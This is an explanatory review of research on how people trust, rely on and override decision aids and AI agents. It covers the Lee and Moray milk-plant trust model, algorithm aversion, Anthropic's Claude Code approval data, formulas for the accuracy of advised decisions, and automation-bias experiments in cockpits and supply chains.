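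Firms may do worse when they don't use good systems. Kayande and colleagues cite a 2005 report that only 5 or 6% of retailers used models to set their prices, while most preferred to go by instinct. Not all of those without a model were making a mistake, since such systems can be expensive and hard to use. *Help that is not recognized* presents more direct evidence from two studies, which found a "serious disconnect" between how users rated decision support systems and how well they performed with them. Its review of earlier research suggests that the link between ratings and performance may be weak or sometimes even negative, so a firm that chose the system its staff liked best could end up with a worse one.

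### Felt and measured benefit with AI tools

Users of recent AI tools have also overrated them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI.

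| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| What programmers expected beforehand | 24% less |
| What programmers believed afterwards | 20% less |
| What METR measured | 19% more |

The programmers had used the tools on their own work for weeks, yet their estimate hardly changed. Each task was different, so they could never see how long the same one would have taken without AI. They may also have mistaken easier work for faster work. In a study by Figliè and colleagues, managers likewise found a chatbot less demanding than a dashboard, but overall they were not reliably faster or more accurate with it.

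The slowdown was measured in programmers who knew their projects very well and used AI tools from early 2025. METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), suggests that newer tools had probably begun to save time. Programmers from the original experiment now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no saving.

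METR considered these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI helped most on those tasks, the true saving was larger than METR measured. The programmers' reluctance may have been well founded, or it may have come from a mistaken impression like the one in 2025. METR could not tell which without data on the tasks they held back.

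## When do people trust an automated system, and when do they step in?

People tend to leave a task to an automated system when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and to take over when they don't. Their trust usually grows slowly while the system works and drops quickly when it fails. The classic evidence comes from a simulated factory, where researchers could cause a fault at a chosen moment and see who took over.

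### The milk plant

In papers published between 1992 and 1996, the psychologist Neville Moray and his colleagues John Lee and Bonnie Muir studied people who ran a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. Milk has to get hot enough to kill bacteria but not so hot that it spoils, so the flow through the pumps has to be balanced against the heat. The operator could do this by hand or leave it to automatic controllers.

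These controllers act without approval, so they are not decision support in the strict sense. But the operator still decides whether to use them, and researchers can easily record when she switches to manual control.

Most studies measure trust in automation only once, at the end of the experiment, but in 1992 Lee and Moray had participants rate it on a ten-point scale after every trial. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes their experiment. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual, and completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

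*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) reports that Lee and Moray told participants they would be assessing the plant's performance, and listed trust as one of four criteria, alongside predictability, dependability and faith. Some participants' trust ratings may therefore reflect how well the plant was running rather than how much they trusted it.

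Muir and Moray found in 1996 that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't harm the plant's output. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they watched it. This saves attention, but an operator is then most likely to miss a fault in a controller that has worked well for months.

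Muir and Moray also reported that trust developed first from faith in the machine, then from its dependability and finally from its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted trust better than faith did. FORRT's database of replications records this as a failure to replicate in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. The order is therefore doubtful, but that does not directly weaken the finding that people use the systems they trust.

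### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray used their ratings to model how trust carries over from one trial to the next. Their equation has this form:

*Trust*(*t*) = φ₁ *Trust*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁ *Performance*(*t*) + *A*₁φ₂ *Performance*(*t* − 1) + *A*₂ *Fault*(*t*) + *A*₂φ₃ *Fault*(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t*)

Here *t* is the current trial and *t* − 1 the one before. The terms mean:

- φ₁ *Trust*(*t* − 1) is the trust left over from the previous trial. If φ₁ is close to 1, people change their minds slowly.
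- *A*₁ *Performance*(*t*) is the effect of how well the plant has just run, and *A*₁φ₂ *Performance*(*t* − 1) is what remains of the effect of the previous trial.
- *A*₂ *Fault*(*t*) is the effect of a fault in this trial. *A*₂ is negative, because faults lower trust. *A*₂φ₃ *Fault*(*t* − 1) is what remains of the effect of a fault in the previous trial.
- *a*(*t*) is random variation that the other terms don't explain.

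An invented example shows one step. Suppose that φ₁ = 0.6, *A*₁ = 0.03, φ₂ = 0.2, *A*₂ = −2 and φ₃ = 0.4, that performance is the percentage of milk that comes out properly pasteurised, and that *Fault* is 1 in a trial with a fault and 0 otherwise. An operator has been getting 90% for some time, and her trust has settled at 8.1. Then a pump fails and output drops to 70%. Leaving out random variation, her trust is now:

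0.6 × 8.1 + 0.03 × 70 + 0.03 × 0.2 × 90 − 2 × 1 = 4.86 + 2.10 + 0.54 − 2.00 = 5.5

If the fault had done no damage and output had stayed at 90%, her trust would still have fallen to 6.1. This fits Muir and Moray's finding that even harmless signs of incompetence reduce trust.

In the next trial the pump works and output is back at 90%, but her trust only reaches 5.6, because the earlier fault still lowers it by 0.8 points. Over the following three good trials it climbs to 6.6, 7.2 and 7.6, which does not quite make up for the 2.6 points she lost in the one bad trial.

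Later researchers kept the idea that trust carries over but questioned the formula. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) compared an equation of this type with a Bayesian model, which treats trust as an estimate that people update with each success or failure. The Bayesian model predicted people's ratings better. One likely reason is that trust stabilizes after long experience with the same system, whereas in the older equation a fault lowers trust as much in the five-hundredth trial as in the fifth. The older equation can also predict trust above the top of the scale. However, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) found that a simple model, in which trust adjusts to performance at a single rate, was a reasonable approximation for people supervising an autonomous system.

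### Trust compared with self-confidence

The equation predicts how much an operator trusts the pump, but not whether she will use automatic or manual control. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, therefore also asked operators how confident they were in controlling the plant by hand. The main result, which Lee and Moray published in 1994, was that operators generally used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher.

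Two operators with the same trust can therefore behave differently if their self-confidence differs. In the invented example, the fault lowered the operator's trust from 8.1 to 5.5. If her self-confidence is 5, she will leave the pump on automatic. If it is 7, she will take over, run the pump by hand for three trials, and switch back when her trust reaches 7.2.

That recovery depends on her seeing the automatic controller work again. If she has switched it off, she won't see this, so her distrust may last long after the repair.

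Trust and self-confidence, together with each operator's bias towards automatic or manual control, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. These figures are high for a study of behaviour, but the individual biases account for part of them. In another experiment, Lee found that the biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation. Some people start out more willing than others to hand over a task, regardless of how the pump has just performed.

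Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic control. The rest continued manually, even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

People can take over from an automated system too readily and then hand control back too late. If they simply compared their trust in the system with their confidence in themselves, we would not expect them to hand it back late unless they stayed confident while failing. They may stay confident because they blame a disturbance for the failure, or because an operator struggling with a pump always feels close to getting it under control.

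### When trust matches the system

Both high and low trust can be justified, so *calibration* is a better test than the level of trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities is *overtrust*, and trust that falls short of them is *distrust*.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse in 1997. *Misuse*, roughly over-reliance, means relying on automation inappropriately, often by overlooking an assumption it depends on. *Disuse*, roughly under-reliance, means rejecting automation that would have helped.

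Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

A person's trust in a system can match its average accuracy and still be wrong in nearly every case. Suppose a planning model is right about 90% of the time for established dryers and 60% of the time for new ones, and a production manager gets equal numbers of each. If she expects it to be right 75% of the time for every product, she is correct about its overall accuracy but trusts it too little on the established dryers and too much on the new ones.

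Lee and See would call this low *functional specificity*, because she trusts everything the system does equally. Trust has *temporal specificity* if it changes as the system's ability changes, for example when a recession makes last year's forecasts useless. It has good *resolution* if large differences in ability lead to large differences in trust. A manager who rates every model between 70% and 75%, although some are right half the time and others nearly always, has poor resolution.

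Even perfect calibration would not let a user identify the wrong recommendations. If the model is right more often than she would be alone, she does best to accept every recommendation, including the wrong ones, unless she has other evidence about a particular case.

People who tend to trust automation can still monitor it carefully. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant. Those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances. They offer this as an idea to investigate, but it is a good reason not to judge people's vigilance by their general attitude to automation.

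Whether people rely on a system or step in depends a good deal on what they base their trust on. Lee and See distinguish between trust based on a system's *performance* (its record), its *process* (how it works) and its *purpose* (what its designers built it to do). A manager who knows only the planning model's record has little basis for judging its first bad mistake. One who also knows that the model assumes stable demand may recognise that the mistake came from an unusual month and that the model will soon be useful again.

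### What people do after an error

Many people stop relying on a system after they see it make mistakes. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between human forecasts and those of a more accurate statistical model, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. The researchers named this *algorithm aversion*.

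Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported nearly the opposite in 2019. They asked people to estimate things such as a person's weight from a photograph or the future popularity of a song, then gave them advice and let them revise their answer. People moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Logg and her colleagues called this *algorithm appreciation*.

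The two results conflict less than their names suggest. The people who turned away from the model had usually seen it make mistakes, while most of Logg's participants had not and could rely on the general reputation of algorithms. In terms of Lee and Moray's equation, Logg's participants trusted the algorithm before the first fault.

The studies also gave participants different alternatives to the algorithm. Logg mainly compared an algorithm with other people. Participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. Experts in national security gave its advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Lee and Moray would have predicted this lower reliance if experts have more confidence in themselves. It also matters that Logg's participants could move part of the way towards the advice, while Dietvorst's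 had to commit to one forecaster.

Both findings therefore describe attitudes to algorithms that can change. People often welcome algorithmic advice at first, particularly on subjects they know little about, but may stop using it when they see it fail or think they can do better themselves.

A strong reaction to failure can be reasonable. Suppose an aid has been right in nine cases out of ten. Another correct answer raises its record from 90% to 91% (ten out of eleven), while a wrong one lowers it to 82% (nine out of eleven). A sensible person would therefore change her opinion about nine times as much after the failure as after the success. But Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake, and that difference needs another explanation.

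Yang and colleagues found other reactions that are hard to justify by an aid's track record. They gave 75 people a memory test in which an aid suggested which of two pictures they had seen before. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. In each of 40 trials, people chose a picture, saw the aid's suggestion and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid.

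Failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. A wrong suggestion lowered trust more if the person's final answer was also wrong, even though the aid had made the same error either way. A correct suggestion raised trust more if the person had been wrong at first. This last reaction is easier to understand, because an aid that corrects someone's mistakes is more useful to them than one that repeats what they already know, but it is still a poor guide to how often the aid is right.

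### Approving and interrupting AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This makes it more like the milk plant's automatic controllers than a planning model, and its users face the same choice between letting it run and taking over.

People also react to an agent's mistakes, although not always by abandoning it. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* (2025) describes a study in which a simulated assistant asked people for personal data. The share of people who chose to let it always use certain data fell from about 83% to 74% when it asked for data that the task didn't need. Trust also varied by task, with about 56% choosing automatic sharing for entertainment but only 22% for finance. People trusted the assistant both too much and too little. Around 90% shared unnecessary data at least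 sometimes, yet people withheld their social security number almost half the time, including in tasks that required it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on real use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users could choose to approve everything in advance, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve, and they could interrupt the agent while it was working.

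| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users of an AI agent approve more of its actions automatically, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic thinks this is because new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users have switched to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

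If so, they differ from Muir and Moray's operators, who watched the automation less as they trusted it more. But there are other possible explanations for the figures. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushed new users towards approving each action. Regular users may also have differed from the start. The auto-approve data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day.

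Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than distrust. In 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic had its own AI sort the reasons. They also don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments or whether interrupting improved the work.

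Anthropic's staff appear to have moved in the opposite direction. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in their sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the earlier trend, which follows users as they gain experience, because the staff figures follow a group of users while the tool improved. People can get quicker at spotting problems and still intervene less because the tool makes fewer mistakes.

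### Approval out of habit

Asking people to approve each action does not ensure that they consider it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. When users review a plan, they judge what to do next, which is probably the part of the work they know most about. Requests to run a command may come dozens of times a day and are nearly always harmless.

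Approving 97% of commands could be reasonable, since a perfectly careful user would approve 99% if 99 out of 100 were safe. To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

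The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support a change in its product. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if people learned to stop reading requests after a long run of harmless ones.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automatic check, instead of user approval, the default for new sessions on several of its plans. This will make later usage data harder to interpret, because a user may now leave the agent to work without having decided to. When users had to switch on automatic approval, doing so was at least some evidence of trust.

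People may also fail to step in because they don't notice that there is a decision to make. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), asked 50 analysts to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible methods, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts, who did not know this, went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

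Neither method was wrong, so this was not over-reliance in the usual sense, and calibration is hard to apply when there is no correct answer to compare trust with. But the analysts often seemed unaware of how much they had relied on the agent, whereas an operator in the milk plant knew whether the pump was on automatic. More than half of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

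## How does following advice change the result?

Advice improves decisions only if people accept right advice much more often than wrong advice. The more accurate the aid, the bigger this difference has to be, so people who overrule a very accurate aid can easily do worse than if they had always followed it. But obedience also leads to errors, and in experiments people have followed wrong prompts even when reliable instruments in front of them showed otherwise.

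### The accuracy of an advised decision

Suppose a production manager decides each month whether to run a second shift, and her planning model recommends yes or no. Three numbers determine how often she will be right:

- *a* is the share of recommendations that are right.
- *u* is the share of right recommendations that she accepts.
- *v* is the share of wrong recommendations that she accepts.

She can be right by accepting a right recommendation, which she does in a share *au* of all months. She can also be right by rejecting a wrong one, because there are only two options and turning down a wrong "yes" leaves her with a right "no". The model is wrong in a share 1 − *a* of months, and she rejects a share 1 − *v* of those recommendations. So:

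*Accuracy* = *au* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*)

If the model is right 80% of the time, and she accepts 90% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones, her accuracy is:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80

She would have been right just as often if she had always followed the model. If she had accepted only 40% of the wrong recommendations, her accuracy would have been 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84, which is better than always following the model.

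Over 100 decisions, the model is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. When *v* is 0.6, she overrides 8 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones, so she makes as many correct decisions as the model. When *v* is 0.4, she still overrides 8 right recommendations but overrides 12 wrong ones, so she makes 4 more correct decisions than the model.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Someone who always obeys has an accuracy of *a*, so the gain from overriding is:

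*Accuracy* − *a* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*) − *a*(1 − *u*)

The first term is the share of decisions in which she rightly overrides the model, and the second is the share in which she wrongly overrides it. So overriding improves the results only when more than half of the overrides are right. A firm can check this from a record of its overrides and their outcomes, without knowing *u* or *v*.

The rule treats all mistakes as equally costly. If running an unnecessary second shift costs $10,000 and failing to run a necessary one costs $50,000, the manager should override a "no" whenever it has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. Most of those overrides may be mistakes, but together they would still save the firm money.

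### Why a better aid is harder to overrule

People who know that an aid is right 80% of the time, but can't tell which recommendations are wrong, do better by always following it than by following it 80% of the time. They may feel that they should match its accuracy by following it about 80% of the time, but they would then accept 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. Their accuracy would be 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which is 12 points below the aid's own.

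How well they need to tell right advice from wrong depends on the aid. Rearranging the formula shows that overriding pays only when:

(1 − *v*) / (1 − *u*) > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The left side is how many times more likely someone is to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one. This ratio has to be above 4 with an aid that is right 80% of the time, and above 19 with one that is right 95% of the time.

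The manager who accepts 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice is six times as likely to reject advice when it is wrong as when it is right. Her overrides help as long as the model is right less than about 86% of the time. If the firm buys a model that is right 95% of the time and she judges its advice equally well, her accuracy will rise from 84% to 88.5%, but it will be 6.5 points lower than if she accepted all of the model's advice.

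This may partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

### When rejecting advice isn't enough

When there are more than two options, a manager who rejects a wrong recommendation still has to find a right answer. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, worked out how this affects the result. The paper dates from the late 1980s but only went online in 2013.

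In its main example, an aid is right 70% of the time and a user working alone is right 60% of the time. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them. When he rejects one, he has less time left to solve the problem himself, so he is right only 40% of the time. His accuracy is:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

He does worse than if he had always obeyed the aid, and worse than if he had never looked at it. The argument rests on four assumptions:

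- The user accepts right and wrong advice equally often.
- Considering the advice takes time and doesn't help him solve the problem.
- After rejecting advice, he is equally likely to be right whether the advice was right or wrong.
- Every answer is simply right or wrong.

Lehner and colleagues defend the first assumption by pointing out that the user is a weaker problem solver than the aid. If he could pick out the aid's mistakes before working on the problem, he would be outperforming it. But checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A manager who could never schedule forty products herself may immediately see that a schedule puts two jobs on the same machine at the same time. She may also have information the aid lacks, such as a retailer's plan to cut its order.

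The second assumption is also debatable, since an aid's reasoning may help even a user who rejects its conclusion. Lehner and colleagues reply that a designer could show the user the analysis without a recommendation. This is a fair point about what the recommendation adds, but most aids present the two together.

Lehner and colleagues then relaxed the first assumption:

| What the user can do | Aid alone | User alone | User with aid |
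|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 50% of right and 50% of wrong advice | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Accepts 70% of right and 30% of wrong advice | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| Accepts 90% of right and 10% of wrong advice | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Predicts correctly, 70% of the time, whether he would succeed alone | 70% | 60% | 74% |

A user who is moderately good at recognising wrong advice does better with the aid than without it, but would do better still by always following its advice. A user who is very good at recognising wrong advice benefits even from a poor aid, as in the third row, where the aid is right less often than the user but the two together do better than either would alone.

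In the last row, the user knows something about his own weaknesses but nothing about the aid's. He works alone when he expects to succeed and otherwise takes the aid's answer. Working alone, he would solve 60 of 100 problems. He recognises 42 of these and solves them himself, and leaves the other 18 to the aid, which solves 12.6. Of the 40 problems he would get wrong, he passes 28 to the aid, which solves 19.6. That makes 74.2 right answers. The calculation assumes that he can decide instantly whether to use the aid, and that the aid is no more likely to solve the problems he finds easy than the ones he finds hard.

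If the aid and the user tend to solve the same problems, combining them helps less. Lehner and colleagues illustrate this with an aid that solves every problem the user can solve, and report a small fall in accuracy, from 68% to 67%. However, the starting figure should be 66%, and they calculated as if the user solved 60% of problems after rejecting advice, although they had assumed 40%. With both errors corrected, accuracy falls from 66% to 61%, so their conclusion is stronger than they thought. They infer that designers may be wrong to build aids that imitate human experts, because such an aid is likely to fail on the same problems as its user.

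The conclusion that users should either always accept advice or always ignore it holds only for people who have no idea when they or the aid will be wrong. Experiments have to determine how close real users are to that, and those experiments need a way to measure it.

### What a single number hides

Researchers measure reliance in several ways, and some of the measures don't show whether the reliance was appropriate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it.

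For numerical estimates, a common measure is the *weight of advice*, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice:

*Weight of advice* = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a manager expects to sell 3,000 dryers, her planning model recommends making 4,000, and she settles on 3,400. She moved 400 of the 1,000 units between her estimate and the advice, so the weight is 400 / 1,000 = 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction inverted, which would give 2.5 here.)

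The weight of advice doesn't show whether she moved too far toward the model's estimate, because that depends on how many dryers customers go on to buy. The right weight would be 0.3 if they buy 3,300 and 0.9 if they buy 3,900. Researchers also can't calculate the weight when her first estimate matches the model's, because there is no gap between the two.

For decisions with a fixed set of options, researchers often report how many final decisions match the advice, or how often people switch to it after first disagreeing. Neither figure measures whether the advice improved the decisions, because people can follow advice that is wrong.

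Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates in 2023 that avoid this problem. People first answer alone, then see the advice and give a final answer. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept the right answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

Both rates are necessary because someone who always follows the advice has a relative AI reliance of 100% but a relative self-reliance of 0%. For someone who never follows it, the rates are reversed.

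### Where the measures disagree

Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same behaviour depending on which cases they count. In the invented example below, someone makes 100 two-option decisions and gets 70 right at first, while the aid gets 80 right. The table uses the labels for the three views of reliance that Raees and Papangelis found in the literature. The traditional view is based only on the advice and the final answer, the appropriateness view is that of Schemmer and colleagues, and the dominance view is based on whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful.

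| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
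| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

This person accepts 72 of the 80 right recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so *u* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.6, as in the manager's case. The final accuracy is again 80%, which is 10 points higher than working alone and the same as accepting every recommendation.

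The labels conflict most where someone corrects a mistake because of the aid. On the traditional view this is appropriate reliance, while on the dominance view it is a beneficial kind of over-reliance. The numbers conflict as well:

| Cases counted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Only cases in which following the advice would change a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse | 6 of 14 (43%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
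| All cases in which the first answer and the advice differed | 6 of 38 (16%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |

The last row uses Raees and Papangelis's formulas for over-reliance and under-reliance. The person's bigger problem is rejecting correct advice under these formulas, but accepting wrong advice under the other two methods.

Much of the disagreement concerns the six cases in which the person and the aid made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out because the person was already wrong, so the aid didn't mislead them. That makes sense for studying how advice changes people's minds. But a hospital that employs a doctor to catch a diagnostic system's errors will want to count such cases, because nobody caught the error. *u* and *v* are the right rates to use for the accuracy of the final decisions.

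The rates proposed by Schemmer and colleagues can still show where there is room for improvement. In the example, relative AI reliance is 16 out of 24 and relative self-reliance is 8 out of 14. If the person keeps every answer that the aid agrees with, then:

*Accuracy* = 0.56 + 0.24 × *relative AI reliance* + 0.14 × *relative self-reliance*

This person would make 2.4 more right decisions in every 100 if their relative AI reliance rose by 10 percentage points, and 1.4 more if their relative self-reliance rose by the same amount. So they have more to gain from accepting right advice than from resisting wrong advice. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 13 measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance, so researchers may be missing some of the errors people make by rejecting right advice.

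Schemmer and colleagues' rates also require people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. Doctors often see an image and the system's mark on it together. People who have already committed to an answer may think harder about the problem or be more reluctant to change their minds, so the rates might be different in the clinic. In addition, 20 of the experiments used people with no special expertise, and 7 used a simulated AI system.

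### Wrong prompts in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the classic experiment on automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They concluded that people without an aid outperformed people with one that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives a detailed account of what appears to be the same experiment, and its figures support a more favourable view of the aid.

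Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong information, but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

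There were 100 events. The aid stayed silent about six of them, and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without an aid had no wrong prompts to follow, and their total implies full marks on those six events.

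Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Skitka calls these misses *omission errors*. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts, which she calls *commission errors*. Only one student followed none of the six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. The correct reading was on the screen every time, so this is a clear case of automation bias.

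The students responded correctly to 94.4% of the right prompts, so *u* is about 0.944 and *v*, for wrong prompts, is 0.65. If the aid's silence counts as wrong advice to do nothing, *v* is 0.53 and *a* is 0.88. The formula then gives:

0.88 × 0.944 + 0.12 × 0.47 ≈ 0.89

A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88 out of 100. The students who had the aid scored 88.7, so their own monitoring added less than one correct response in 100. They departed from wrong advice about 5.6 times and from right advice about 5.0 times, so barely more than half of their departures were from wrong advice. Some of the departures from right advice may have been slips or slow reactions rather than decisions to overrule the aid.

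People did better with the aid overall but much worse when it failed. Skitka and colleagues' conclusion is true of the events on which the aid failed but not of the whole task. The size of the contrast is also partly due to the scoring, which counted any button press as noticing an unannounced event but required the correct button for an ordinary event.

Students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it, and found the task just as difficult. Following a prompt without checking it might have been sensible if it had freed them to concentrate on the joystick, but it did not. They also did not overrate the aid. On average, they estimated that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

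The students may have followed wrong prompts without looking at the gauges, or looked and believed the aid anyway, or looked without taking in what they saw. The scores don't show which of these happened. In correlations across 39 students, those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, while those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges followed more.

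In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with crews of two. Those working alone followed 54% of the wrong prompts and missed 31% of the unannounced events. The crews did no better on either measure, even though each had a second person responsible for watching the same screen.

### Do experts resist wrong advice?

Professional pilots have also followed false warnings, so the problem is not limited to students, who may care little about missing a gauge in a flight simulator. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of five other signs of a fire that they could check.

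In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Other pilots might reasonably disagree and prefer losing a healthy engine to ignoring a real fire. *v* was close to 1 here, but for only one event. The result gives no value for *u*, so we can't tell from it whether the pilots would have done better by trusting the warning system less.

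Aviation Today also reports that other researchers found 75% of crews with automatic fault-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. The difference suggests that the equipment influenced the decision and that the pilots were not simply quick to shut down engines.

Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow the system. Mosier and colleagues, however, found that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the aid had not announced. Experience may help people recognise a wrong recommendation without helping them notice when one is missing.

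### A defective aid in the supply chain

The aid in the cockpit experiment was usually right. In *Defective Still Deflective*, Brauner, Calero Valdez and colleagues tested a less reliable one. Twenty people looked at tables of stock levels and expected demand and decided whether any product was about to run out. They worked without an aid, with a traffic light that was always right, and with one that was wrong half the time, which is no better than chance. After every decision, they found out whether they had been right.

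| | Accuracy, all tables | Accuracy, 12-line tables | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 92.6% | 90.0% | 4.7 s |
| Correct aid | 95.1% | 93.2% | 3.0 s |
| Defective aid | 86.5% | 79.0% | 4.1 s |

With *a* = 0.5, an accuracy of 86.5% means that:

0.5*u* + 0.5(1 − *v*) = 0.865, so *u* − *v* = 0.73

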